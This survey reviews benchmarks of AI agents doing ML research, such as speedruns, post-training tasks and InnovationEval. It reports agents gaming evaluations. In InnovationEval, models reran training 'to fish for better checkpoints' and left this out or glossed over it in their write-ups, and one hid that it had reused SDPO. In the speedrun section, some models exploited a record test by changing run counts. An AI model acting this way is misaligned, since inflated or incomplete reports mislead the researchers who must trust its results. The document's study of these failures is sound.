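Most tasks come with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs and a time limit of 5 to 48 hours. The agents work in a platform called ResearchGym, which is separate from Garikaparthi and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. The platform lets an agent control several machines, leave jobs running in the background, and sleep while a model trains. It can also save the whole state of an experiment and resume from that point.

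An agent may submit three times during the task and is scored once more at the end. The scoring scripts run outside its workspace, which makes them harder to tamper with. Thirteen annotators spent three days to two weeks on each task and reproduced the original paper's result as the human reference point. The usual score is about 80 times the floor-and-ceiling score from TRACES, with the baseline as the floor and the published method as the ceiling. An agent that beats the published method can therefore score above 80.

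One loss-design task has a verifier that checks more than accuracy. The task concerns entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. During GRPO training, entropy often collapses early, and the model gives nearly the same answer every time. The answers in a group then get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

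The agent may change only the code that computes the advantage and the loss. It uses that code to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems for up to 24 hours. The verifier multiplies a score for accuracy by a score for entropy, so a zero on either gives a total of zero. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.5. GPT-5 scored 8.2 on one submission but finished with 0.1.

### What four models scored in 2025

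These are the final scores, with all the models in the same simple harness. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which Claude received a hint describing the reference solution.

| Task type | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GLM-4.5 | Kimi K2 | Claude with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 25.5 | 8.4 | 15.3 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Data filtering | 30.9 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
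| Data augmentation | 22.7 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Loss design | 13.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| Reward design | 11.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 15.1 |
| Scaffold construction | 36.6 | 60.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 21.0 |
| Average over tasks | 24.0 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 13.9 |

Without hints, 38 of the 80 runs scored zero and only five reached a score of 80. GPT-5 had two of those five, both in scaffold construction, which is close to ordinary software engineering. Its programs retried after a timeout and enforced a strict answer format.

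All four models did better on the data tasks than on loss and reward design. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how much error each kind of task tolerates. A dataset with some bad examples is still useful, and an agent can score fairly well just by finding data on the right topic. But a slightly wrong loss or reward can make training diverge or teach the model unwanted behavior.

That is plausible, but the runs often failed before the quality of a reward could matter. GPT-5 tended to check on training repeatedly after starting it, which ended its runs early. GLM-4.5 sometimes gave its tools the wrong settings and stalled before training began. It used only eight minutes of the 24 hours allowed for the screen-action task. Kimi K2 mostly couldn't write working code. Claude did better largely because its code ran and it sat idle while the model trained.

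Across the four models, 70% of the loss and reward runs scored zero, compared with 40% of the data runs. Among runs that scored above zero, the averages were closer, at 15 for loss and reward and 23 for data.

The two groups of tasks also differed in the help agents received. Agents could use the internet for data construction and augmentation but not for loss or reward design. Wu and colleagues added scripts to the augmentation tasks after finding that even the best model couldn't generate and save training data correctly.

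The evidence on reward design itself is limited because there are only two reward tasks. All four models scored zero on the search-engine task. On the screen-action task, Claude scored 23.1 and Kimi K2 scored 6.5.

The hint experiment suggests a shortage of ideas wasn't the agents' main problem. Wu and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher following the hints would get about 80% of the score, but Claude averaged 13.9 with them, less than it had without them. It still scored zero on the search-engine task. The hints helped Claude with loss design, mostly because its score on the entropy task rose from 4.5 to 29.4.

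On the data tasks, Wu and colleagues think Claude tried to copy methods that were too complicated for it to code, whereas its own simpler methods had worked. Its score on one augmentation task, which involved predicting how people's mental states change, fell from 86.3 to 5.0. A drop that large also shows how much a single run can affect an average over two or three tasks.

### A run that stopped too soon

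Wu and colleagues describe a run in which the agent was on its second attempt at training a model. The job needed about ten hours, and the agent had 21 left. The agent looked at the log and wrote that training was "progressing very slow". It noted that it had limited time and only three submissions, proposed a third, simpler approach that might train faster, and then killed the job.

If the agent had waited, it would have had a trained model and 11 hours left to test it or try something else. On PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5 made the opposite mistake by starting a run that was too long for its time limit. Comparing the expected running time with the time left would have prevented both mistakes.

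In another run, an agent lost track of what its GPUs were doing. At step 174, it started a server to get answers from a model it had trained. At step 229, while the server was still running, it launched a training job that needed every GPU on the same machine. The job crashed when it tried to allocate 892 megabytes of memory on a GPU with 776 free. Wu and colleagues blame the model's memory and attention. The harness may have contributed, since it summarises the older half of the agent's context when space runs out, and a summary can easily omit that a server is running.

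A third agent had to write reasoning for a set of questions and answers, to be used for training a model. It pasted each pair into the same template, which began with a line about working step by step, listed some generic steps, and then gave the answer. A model trained on this would learn to write that it was reasoning without actually doing so. Wu and colleagues often saw such templates after an agent had failed to generate real reasoning with vLLM, a fast program for running language models. Other agents ran large jobs with a much slower library, which took up time they needed for training.

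Wu and colleagues emphasise that agents took over 11 hours to reach their best performance, compared with 1.75 hours on PaperBench, a benchmark for reproducing papers. But Claude's runs lasted only 5.1 hours on average, so the late improvement must come from a few long runs. Claude's run on the task of choosing 800 maths problems took 11.5 hours and scored 81.4, one of the best results in the study.

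### Results since then

The four models date from May to August 2025. Agents have since become much better at post-training, as the rise in PostTrainBench scores shows. Because so many InnovatorBench runs failed in execution, current agents would probably score much higher.

*Interaction As Intelligence Part2* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, shows that training on research tasks helps even an older model. People supervised agents during these tasks, in sessions that could last more than 30 hours. They stepped in only when an agent went off course, and gave general advice, such as to read a library's instructions to learn how to register a dataset. The team then trained the older model, GLM-4.5, on the sessions, leaving out the bad steps.

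Its InnovatorBench score rose by more than 50%, and it scored 28% higher than a version trained without human guidance. If it started from the 11.9 in the table, a 50% gain would bring it to about 18, still below Claude Sonnet 4. The trained model also worked longer before stopping.

### Agent² RL-Bench: building the training loop

In *Agent² RL-Bench*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether agents can build and run a whole reinforcement-learning pipeline. They argued that existing benchmarks did not test this because supervised fine-tuning alone was enough to do well on them. The benchmark's code is part of RD-Agent, Microsoft's project for automating research and development.

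The agent starts each run with a base model, data, instructions and a grading service. It trains the model, submits the result, reads the score and tries again until its budget runs out. The software records every submission and code change, then generates a report on the run, so researchers can see which method produced the best result.

The six tasks fall into three levels. At the first, the agent trains a target model on fixed data with rule-based rewards. At the second, the model must learn to satisfy a judge's assessments. At the third, the model must act in an environment, and the agent must build the loop that collects the model's actions, rewards them, updates the model and repeats. This loop has more components than fine-tuning, and an error in any of them can ruin the training.

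The most impressive result is on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, where one agent raised the target model's score from about 5 (5.97 in the original version of the paper, 4.85 in the revised one) to 93.28. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* collects published ALFWorld results of about 73% to 83% for GRPO and about 93% for the best newer methods. The researchers behind those results used various base models and test conditions, so this doesn't prove that the agent matched them, but its score is clearly in the range of good human work.

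Chen and colleagues describe the agent as "RL-only", yet it used supervised fine-tuning as a warm-up before GRPO. The advantage formula shows why a warm-up matters. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts at a task, all eight fail with probability 0.95^8, or 66%. When only success is rewarded, those groups provide no training signal. At a success rate of 50%, all eight attempts have the same outcome less than 1% of the time. The 88-point gain therefore comes from both stages, and fine-tuning may have made the reinforcement learning possible.

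ALFWorld was also the only task where online reinforcement learning produced the best final model, and supervised methods did better on the others. On DeepSearchQA, which tests web research, the gain was 2.75 points, within the evaluation's noise.

This could mean that agents are bad at reinforcement learning, or that fine-tuning was the better use of a small budget, and a good engineer might also have chosen it. A benchmark that lets agents choose their method can't easily distinguish between these explanations.

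On the interactive tasks, changing the model within one harness raised the improvement from almost nothing to 78 points. The May 2026 revision of *Agent² RL-Bench* describes such gaps as differences between single runs, so they are a poor basis for ranking models. It concludes that agents sometimes get online reinforcement learning to work but rarely do so reliably.

One task in *Singularity-Bench* (2026) requires the agent to improve a model at terminal work using policy-gradient reinforcement learning, such as GRPO, and forbids supervised fine-tuning and distillation. The agent starts with a minimal framework and has to build the rest of the system, in which the model issues commands, a sandbox runs them and returns the results, and a program checks whether the model solved the task.

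The agent competes with a human baseline that uses Miles, an existing reinforcement-learning framework. Supplied verifiers compute the rewards on 655 training tasks, so the agent is tested on building the training system rather than designing the reward. Without a supervised warm-up, training depends on the base model solving some of those tasks from the start.

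## Speedruns and automated recipe search

Agents in the post-training benchmarks start from a pretrained model, whereas a speedrun tests work on pretraining. The entrant gets a script that trains a small language model and edits it to reach a set held-out loss in the least time. Because the loss is fixed, entrants can't save time by training a worse model. TRACES has a speedrun task, on which no agent averaged above 0.15. The best-known speedrun began as a contest between people.

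### The NanoGPT speedrun

In *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's public code repository, Jordan sets the task of training a neural network to a loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100 GPUs. At that loss, the model is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones (e^3.28 ≈ 27). The target matches the loss that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reached when he trained a version of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

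Karpathy's code took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contributors had cut this to three minutes by January 2025, made little progress until July, and then reached 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. METR (2026) counted 77 records from 36 contributors by March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than Karpathy's code.

Each speedrun record comes with a date, the exact code change and usually an explanation, so a benchmark designer gets a human reference point without recruiting anyone. The designer can give an agent the script from a given date and see how much of people's later progress it can match. Beating a late record is much harder than improving a deliberately slowed script, because so many people have already searched for improvements.

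But record dates are a poor measure of effort, because five months between two records could represent a year of combined work or a few weekends. METR also points out that the history leaves out failed ideas. The solutions are public, so they may be in an agent's training data. Starting the agent from the latest record prevents it from copying later ones, though its training data may still include a paper with a useful idea that no contributor has tried.

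### Reproducing the records with hints

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns the first 21 records into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent gets one record's script and tries to match the speed of the next. The benchmark leaves out one record whose speedup came entirely from upgrading PyTorch, the software library the script runs on.

The agent may get one or more of three kinds of hint about the change a human made: pseudocode, a prose description, or a short imitation of a research paper. The task then tests whether the agent can implement a known idea, whereas an agent given no hint has to find an improvement itself.

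If the starting script takes time t_i, the next human record takes t_(i+1) and the agent's script takes t′, the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers is

(t_i − t′) / (t_i − t_(i+1))

Suppose the starting script takes 10 minutes and the next record takes 8. An agent that cuts the time to 9.2 minutes recovers 0.8 / 2 = 0.4 of the speedup. An unchanged script scores 0, and one that takes 7.5 minutes scores 1.25.

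The benchmark's overall score is the average over the 19 tasks, so a record that saved ten minutes counts as much as one that saved five seconds. Scores on the late records are sensitive to timing noise. If two records are five seconds apart, one second of random variation changes the agent's share by 0.2.

Zhao and colleagues let each agent try 20 scripts per task, with up to an hour for each on eight H100s. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the speedup on average. These are the highest averages with hints:

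| Model | Best average share recovered |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 |

o3-mini's share was 0.40 to 0.43 with pseudocode alone, but never above 0.26 with the prose description. Pseudocode is already partway from an idea to a program, so this suggests that implementation was a large part of the problem, as it was on InnovatorBench. One record depended on FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that may have been too new for the models to know about. When the researchers added an explanation of the tool to the prompt, o3-mini's share on that record fell from 0.10 to 0.06.

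The agents also struggled to build on their own work. In a separate experiment, o3-mini had all three hints but started each task from its own previous script instead of the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and agents have improved a lot since then. The benchmark is now mostly useful as a record of how early agents performed.

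### Autoresearch

In 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, an open-source project that has an agent improve training code in a loop. As NVIDIA describes it, the agent turns a goal into hypotheses, edits the code, tests the edit and keeps the ideas that improve the metric. A person sets the goal and reviews the results.

The metric in autoresearch is held-out bits per byte, according to *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026). This is the loss on the held-out text, converted to bits and divided by the text's length in bytes. A loss of 3.28 per token, with tokens averaging 4.5 bytes, comes to 3.28 / (0.693 × 4.5) = 1.05 bits per byte. Without this conversion, an agent could improve its score by splitting the text into shorter tokens, which are easier to predict.

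When scores are noisy, an agent that keeps every edit that improves the score can keep edits that don't help. If it tried 100 changes that had no effect, random variation would still produce about four new best scores, and the agent would keep those changes. The loop also discards a change that helps only in combination with another. An agent can avoid both problems by repeating experiments when scores are close and retrying old ideas, but this requires more runs.

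Karpathy used autoresearch to speed up nanochat, his project for training a small chatbot cheaply, and METR cites this as evidence that agents can accelerate AI research. The contest described in nanochat's *Leaderboard* also seeks the shortest training time on eight H100s, but it has a harder target than the NanoGPT speedrun. The model must beat the largest GPT-2, which has 1.6 billion parameters, on an average of 22 tests.

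Other researchers have since used autoresearch as a test or adapted it. Cai and colleagues trained small Qwen models on GPT-5's attempts at automatically generated research tasks, and report that the trained models then did better on autoresearch. NVIDIA had Codex with GPT-5.5 apply the method to counting coloured stars in pictures, and the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model rose from 25.0% to 96.9%. This result is stronger evidence of the agent's ability to run the whole process than of its skill with recipes, because a program draws the pictures and can supply as many correct examples as needed.

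In *NanoGPT-Bench*, Intology, a company that builds research agents, ran Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch on the speedrun. The agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s, without internet access, and recovered only 9.3% of the progress that humans had made over five months of records. They used most of their compute tuning hyperparameters.

### Agents that set records

By April 2026, the official history credited four records to an AI system together with a person. METR lists them:

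| Record | System | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Faster communication between GPUs, and gates on connections that skip layers |
| 60 | Locus (Intology) | Several steps of the loss calculation merged into one GPU program |
| 69 | Aster | Better memory access in GPU code |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter sequences early in training |

All four are specialised research systems rather than general coding agents. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the script's settings, a problem people had missed for months. It is hard to say how much credit the systems deserve, because their developers didn't disclose how much computing they used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work.

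General coding agents set a record in the nanogpt speedrun in May. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, describes two weeks of work by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The agents worked on a newer track that fixes the model and data. Entrants may change only the optimizer, its settings and schedules, and the initial weights, and the entry that needs the fewest training steps wins. Most entries build on Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun. Muon treats the update to each weight matrix as a whole and uses a short calculation to make it about equally strong in every direction.

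The best human entry took 2,990 steps. After about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 H200-hours, Claude Code reached 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950, improvements of 2% and 1.3%. People intervened to help about 100 times, partly because Claude Code repeatedly said it had run out of ideas and waited for instructions. In its first session, it sat idle for about 22 hours.

The winning recipe also depended on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contributor had recently published. Claude Code found the variant only because the researchers had to restart the agent, and the new session downloaded the latest entries. Neither agent reliably checked for new human work once it was running.

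### Eighteen models without the internet

In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs on the same track with 18 models and no internet access. Each run had eight H200s, far more compute than developers use in their own tests. Anthropic's test, for example, has agents speed up training on CPUs. The agents in the Prime Intellect runs started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps. The best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps, which was not yet officially accepted.

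The share of that gap an agent closes follows the same formula as before. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, so its share is

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 82%

Here are some of the other results:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
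| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 27% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, so the order of Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is weak evidence that one is better than the other. Most models had at least three runs, and the researchers extended only the most promising one. Fable 5 also took three times as long as Opus 5 to reach its final result, but Prime Intellect found that these two models led whether it compared models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal numbers of tokens.

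The spread between models, from 7% to 82%, could by itself explain why Intology's figure of 9.3% is so much lower than the best results here. GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in the May experiment, where it had access to human entries and a huge amount of computing, but stopped at 3,234 here without either. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap came from the human entries, but the results fit Prime Intellect's earlier conclusion that the agents needed those entries to keep improving.

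To claim a record, an agent must run its recipe eight times on fixed random seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, rather than 3.28. With this margin, a recipe whose true average loss is exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in 1,000 claims. (If the scores are normally distributed, this implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0013.) An agent that made 100 such claims would still have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false record. The number of runs is now fixed because some models in earlier experiments exploited the test by changing how many runs they did.

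The models mostly had similar ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weaker models abandoned a family of methods after a single bad run, or treated crashes in their own code as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique because of its own scaling error. Stronger models reran experiments with close results on three seeds, and retested failed ideas after the recipe changed. Fable 5 also tried combining pairs of changes that had each made results worse alone, and found some pairs that helped.

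The instructions included a slightly high estimate of the noise between runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent made its own measurement of the noise, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. Measuring the noise is much better practice than adjusting data based on one noisy score, as the Curation-Bench agents did.

None of this includes the cost of the human work that the agents were trying to match. In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that compares agents with human spending on problems that people have already optimised heavily. It shows how scores rise with spending, instead of giving a single pass or fail. Prime Intellect says METR has tested six agents on the original timed speedrun, with limits of five days and $10,000 each.

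### Tuning known settings and finding new methods

Speedrun records range from changing one number to inventing a component. Record 18 only lowered a cap on the model's output scores from 30 to 15. Record 12 gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, somebody else's newly released method. Two other records introduced new research: Muon in record 3, and Paired Head Attention, a new form of the mechanism that lets a model relate tokens to each other, in record 58.

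METR classified all 77 records along these lines with help from Claude Code. Imported ideas account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas for 3.0-fold and invented ideas for 1.6-fold. Multiplied together, these roughly match the total speedup of 31-fold. On a separate scale of how obvious each idea was, shallow and moderate ideas account for a 21-fold speedup and deep ideas for about 1.5-fold. An agent that could only tune and import would still have been a valuable contributor, especially early on.

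The agents' successes so far are nearly all of this kind. The four official records made shallow to moderate changes, using imported or adapted ideas. Claude Code's record in May combined Contra-Muon with SOAP, another existing optimizer, which it used for some of the weights, and retuned some settings. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, the agents made many proposals, but none improved the baseline. In August, Prime Intellect again found no fundamentally new method in any run. Intology's agents sometimes reasoned about new algorithms but then avoided implementing them.

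Four official records are too few to show that agents are less inventive than people. About a third of the human-dominated records after the first 20 were inventions, so four records picked at random would include no inventions about 20% of the time. The August experiment is stronger evidence because it covers far more work, but Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of novelty reflects a limit of the models or of the speedrun. Human entrants in other contests also do well by tuning. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, about a training contest held after coding agents became common, says that some of the strongest results came from careful tuning of existing components. One notable entry combined improvements from earlier entries.

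Poor tuning can also hide a good new method. In May, the agents sometimes tried a new optimizer without adjusting the learning rate, so they compared an untuned optimizer with a recipe that people had refined for months. The researchers suspect that some of the ideas rejected this way were good. An agent may therefore need to get better at tuning before it can recognise a new method that works.

Agents can make theoretical arguments for a change, but only training shows whether they hold. Kimi K3 wrote a small simulation of the calculation in Muon that evens out the update, and found coefficients that let the update's strength vary by only 0.1% between directions. With the standard coefficients, the simulated strength ranged from 0.68 to 1.13. But the model trained with the new coefficients was slightly worse, with a loss of 3.289 instead of 3.287. Unless the two runs used the same seed,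 a gap that small could be noise, but the change clearly didn't bring a large gain.

### From a small run to a large one

A change that helps in an 86-second run may not improve the recipes for large models that AI laboratories care about. Removing two seconds of start-up time is a 2% gain in the speedrun but makes no practical difference in a run that lasts weeks. A learning rate tuned for a model with 124 million parameters may be wrong for one with 100 billion. Some additions may also teach a small model something that a larger one would have learned anyway.

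The opposite error is harder to notice. Take two invented changes, and suppose each one's effect changes steadily as the model grows:

| Model size | Saving from change A | Saving from change B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% | −2% |
| 1 billion | 5% | 3% |
| 10 billion | 2.5% | 8% |
| 100 billion | 1.25% | 13% |

A speedrun would keep A and reject B, although B is worth ten times as much to a laboratory training the largest model. Speedruns may often miss the most important improvements in this way. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues that found the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a LessWrong analysis of the speedrun, also warns that the contest doesn't capture such effects, though it calls the contest a fascinating model of how algorithms improve.

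Some speedrun ideas have transferred to larger models or longer training runs. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, both far larger models, adopted Muon. In a January 2026 note quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that nanochat could outperform the original GPT-2 after 3.04 hours of training, for about $73, and that many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun. That training run is roughly 100 times as long as the speedrun's. These are only known successes, and estimating how often ideas transfer would also require counting the ones that failed on larger models.

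### The OpenRSI Index

Trying each recipe at several model sizes tests transfer directly. OpenRSI, a project led by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and an Amazon laboratory, published a preview of such a test in September 2026. In its pretraining task, the agent designs an optimizer, and the benchmark compares that optimizer with AdamH, the human baseline, at six model sizes. The models come from Marin, an open project at Stanford for developing language models.

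| Rung | Parameters | Training tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 550 million | 2.9 billion | 17.6 |
| E1 | 837 million | 3.6 billion | 27.6 |
| E2 | 998 million | 5.0 billion | 31.0 |
| E3 | 1.4 billion | 10.6 billion | 302.5 |
| E4 | 1.9 billion | 14.8 billion | 286.2 |
| E5 | 2.5 billion | 18.6 billion | 2,932.1 |

An agent's full run takes 18,432 H100-hours, equivalent to 128 GPUs for six days. Training one model at every size takes about 3,600 H100-hours, so an agent could do this five times. The largest model accounts for more than 80% of that compute each time. An agent could do 166 E0 runs with the compute needed for one E5 run, but it would then have to judge from the small models which ideas to try on a large one. Engineers at AI laboratories face the same decision, which the ordinary speedrun does not include.

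Training even the largest model takes only about 0.25% of the GPU time that the Olmo team spent pretraining its 32-billion-parameter model. A method whose advantage grows from E0 to E5 is a better candidate for a large run than one tested at a single size, but the trend could still change at larger scales.

OpenRSI describes the project as early-stage and says the sample tasks may change. It also plans tasks for other stages of model development, including a reinforcement-learning task that uses 20,864 H100-hours per run. At $2 per GPU-hour, one attempt at the pretraining task would cost about $37,000, so repeating it enough times to measure the variation between runs would be expensive.

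## InnovationEval and the developers' own measurements

The speedrun agents mostly tuned and combined existing methods. InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests whether an agent can devise a training method as good as one that people have recently published. Owen and Bye (2026) summarise the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and answer "Not yet". Anthropic and OpenAI have reported much more impressive results from measuring their own models.

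### A new training method from scratch

In InnovationEval, the agent has to develop a new post-training technique that beats a strong existing one. It does the whole project, from thinking of ideas to coding them, running experiments and deciding when to stop. It has 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and no internet access.

The human reference point is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The two models in the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper, so they couldn't recall the method. Owen and Bye report how much of SDPO's improvement over the baseline each agent achieved.

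GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous assessment and 15% after Owen and Bye made two corrections. They removed the part of the gain that came from repeating training runs, and they compared scores after similar amounts of training time because Sol's technique made training much slower.

The second correction can matter a lot. Suppose that after five hours of training, the baseline scores 50 and SDPO scores 60. The agent's technique scores 54 after the same number of training steps, which looks like 40% of SDPO's gain, but those steps take ten hours. If it scored only 52 after five hours, the corrected figure would be 20%.

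Even Sol's 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that it already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement at all.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When their ideas didn't work, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

This can make an ineffective technique appear to work. Suppose a technique has no effect, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true score on average. If SDPO's gain were five points, the technique would appear to achieve about 30% of it.

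Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was cheating or confusion, although the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Both models also barely acknowledged the existing work behind the methods in their write-ups. Someone at a laboratory would have to check every such result, which would use up part of the time the agent was meant to save.

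### Models that already knew the answer

Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the test, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. They did better than the earlier models but still didn't match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments failed.

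Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it too fell short of the published result. So a lack of ideas can't fully explain the low scores. As with the hints in InnovatorBench, an agent that knew what to do often couldn't make it work.

The results come from a single paper, which is a demanding reference point. SDPO is worth comparing with because it succeeded, while many teams that try to invent a training method fail. Owen and Bye describe no human team that had the same 3,000 GPU-hours. A typical researcher might also have achieved 15% of the gain, or nothing.

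By the test's standard, the answer would change if an agent matched a paper's gains with a technique new to it. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and plan to expand and repeat the test. They will need new papers each time, because models eventually learn the old ones from their training data.

### FrontierML and FrontierCS 2

Two other tests from late 2026 differ mainly in how much feedback the agents get. Synthetic Sciences, a startup backed by Y Combinator, presented FrontierML on 19 November. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that the test has 25 machine-learning research challenges, including reinforcement learning, self-distillation and pretraining a language model without backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to change a network's weights.

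An agent has 12 hours per challenge in the startup's virtual laboratory, which provides H100 GPUs, scientific papers, datasets and tools for generating synthetic data. It doesn't have direct access to the criteria for judging its final result, so it has to choose its own measure of progress and decide how much to trust that measure. A hidden evaluation then scores the model or method it submits.

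None of the five models reached the benchmark's "high-performance" level on any challenge. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best average, 0.523 on a normalised scale, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Radar Digital gives no number for the high-performance level and doesn't say whether it reflects human work, so the result doesn't show how far the agents were from a skilled engineer. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the challenges with full records of the agents' work, so outsiders can examine how the agents failed.

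Agents did much better on *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of 48 tasks from 13 areas of computer science, including machine-learning systems, databases and robotics. In each task, the agent gets a paper's code with the main contribution deleted and must write something that beats the deleted part. The best of 12 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of its runs.

In FrontierCS 2, the agent can submit a change at any time and get a score on development tests, although the final tests stay hidden. In FrontierML, the agent has to judge its own progress. That difference probably explains part of the gap, but the two benchmarks also have different tasks and pass marks. A FrontierCS 2 task starts with working software that has a piece missing, so the designers have already decided which part of the system the agent should improve.

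### Research questions without a score

Some research has no agreed score. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues, a Princeton-led team, published two case studies of agents doing this kind of work. They had doubts about relying on ordinary peer review, which Sakana AI had used to evaluate an earlier automated system. One of that system's three papers had scored high enough for acceptance.

The Princeton team instead asked researchers who had written two unpublished papers for their main research questions, gave the questions to agents, and had the same researchers review the results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, calls this a shadow evaluation. Reviewers who have spent months on a question can judge an answer more closely than a busy conference reviewer, and the agent can't find the original paper online.

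The two questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a certain type of neural network. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model calls and additional GPU credits for each question.

The agents handled the engineering well. They set up their GPU machines, reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese-language account from Nature Portfolio, adds that they didn't get stuck on errors they couldn't solve, caught their own fabrications and didn't engage in reward hacking.

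The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre" and suspected that the agent had chosen its results after the fact.

The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Automated reviews identified many of the problems human reviewers later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings. When the review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

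The two runs also used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, and one agent declared its project finished seven hours early. Many agents on PostTrainBench likewise stopped well before their ten hours were up.

A better harness might have prevented some of these failures. Some researchers quoted in the Chinese account thought the agents needed tighter constraints, and the Princeton team is still improving its harness. A program could easily stop an agent from ignoring a page limit or finishing early, but detecting when a promising idea deserves another week would be much harder to program. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, had the same kinds of failure, so the failures aren't specific to Claude or to one harness.

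Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and, as the team acknowledges, may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had only six days for problems that had taken the reviewers months. A human newcomer with six days might have had a paper rejected too, though probably for different reasons.

### Anthropic's training-code task

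In Anthropic's best-known measurement of research engineering, a model has to speed up code that trains a small language model on CPUs. Anthropic reported a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

The 52 refers to the speed of the code, so it doesn't mean that the model works 52 times as fast as an engineer. How much human work it represents depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. A fourfold speed-up is two doublings, and a 52-fold speed-up is about 5.7. Here are two possible cases:

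| Assumption | Human time for 4× | Human time for 52× |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes the same time | 4–8 hours | 11–23 hours |
| Each doubling takes twice as long as the last | 4–8 hours | 68–136 hours |

An estimate for the fourfold speed-up alone can't show whether the model did the equivalent of two days' work or several weeks'. METR raises this problem about AI research benchmarks in general. Most have no human baseline, and the rest usually have one only for eight or 40 hours of work.

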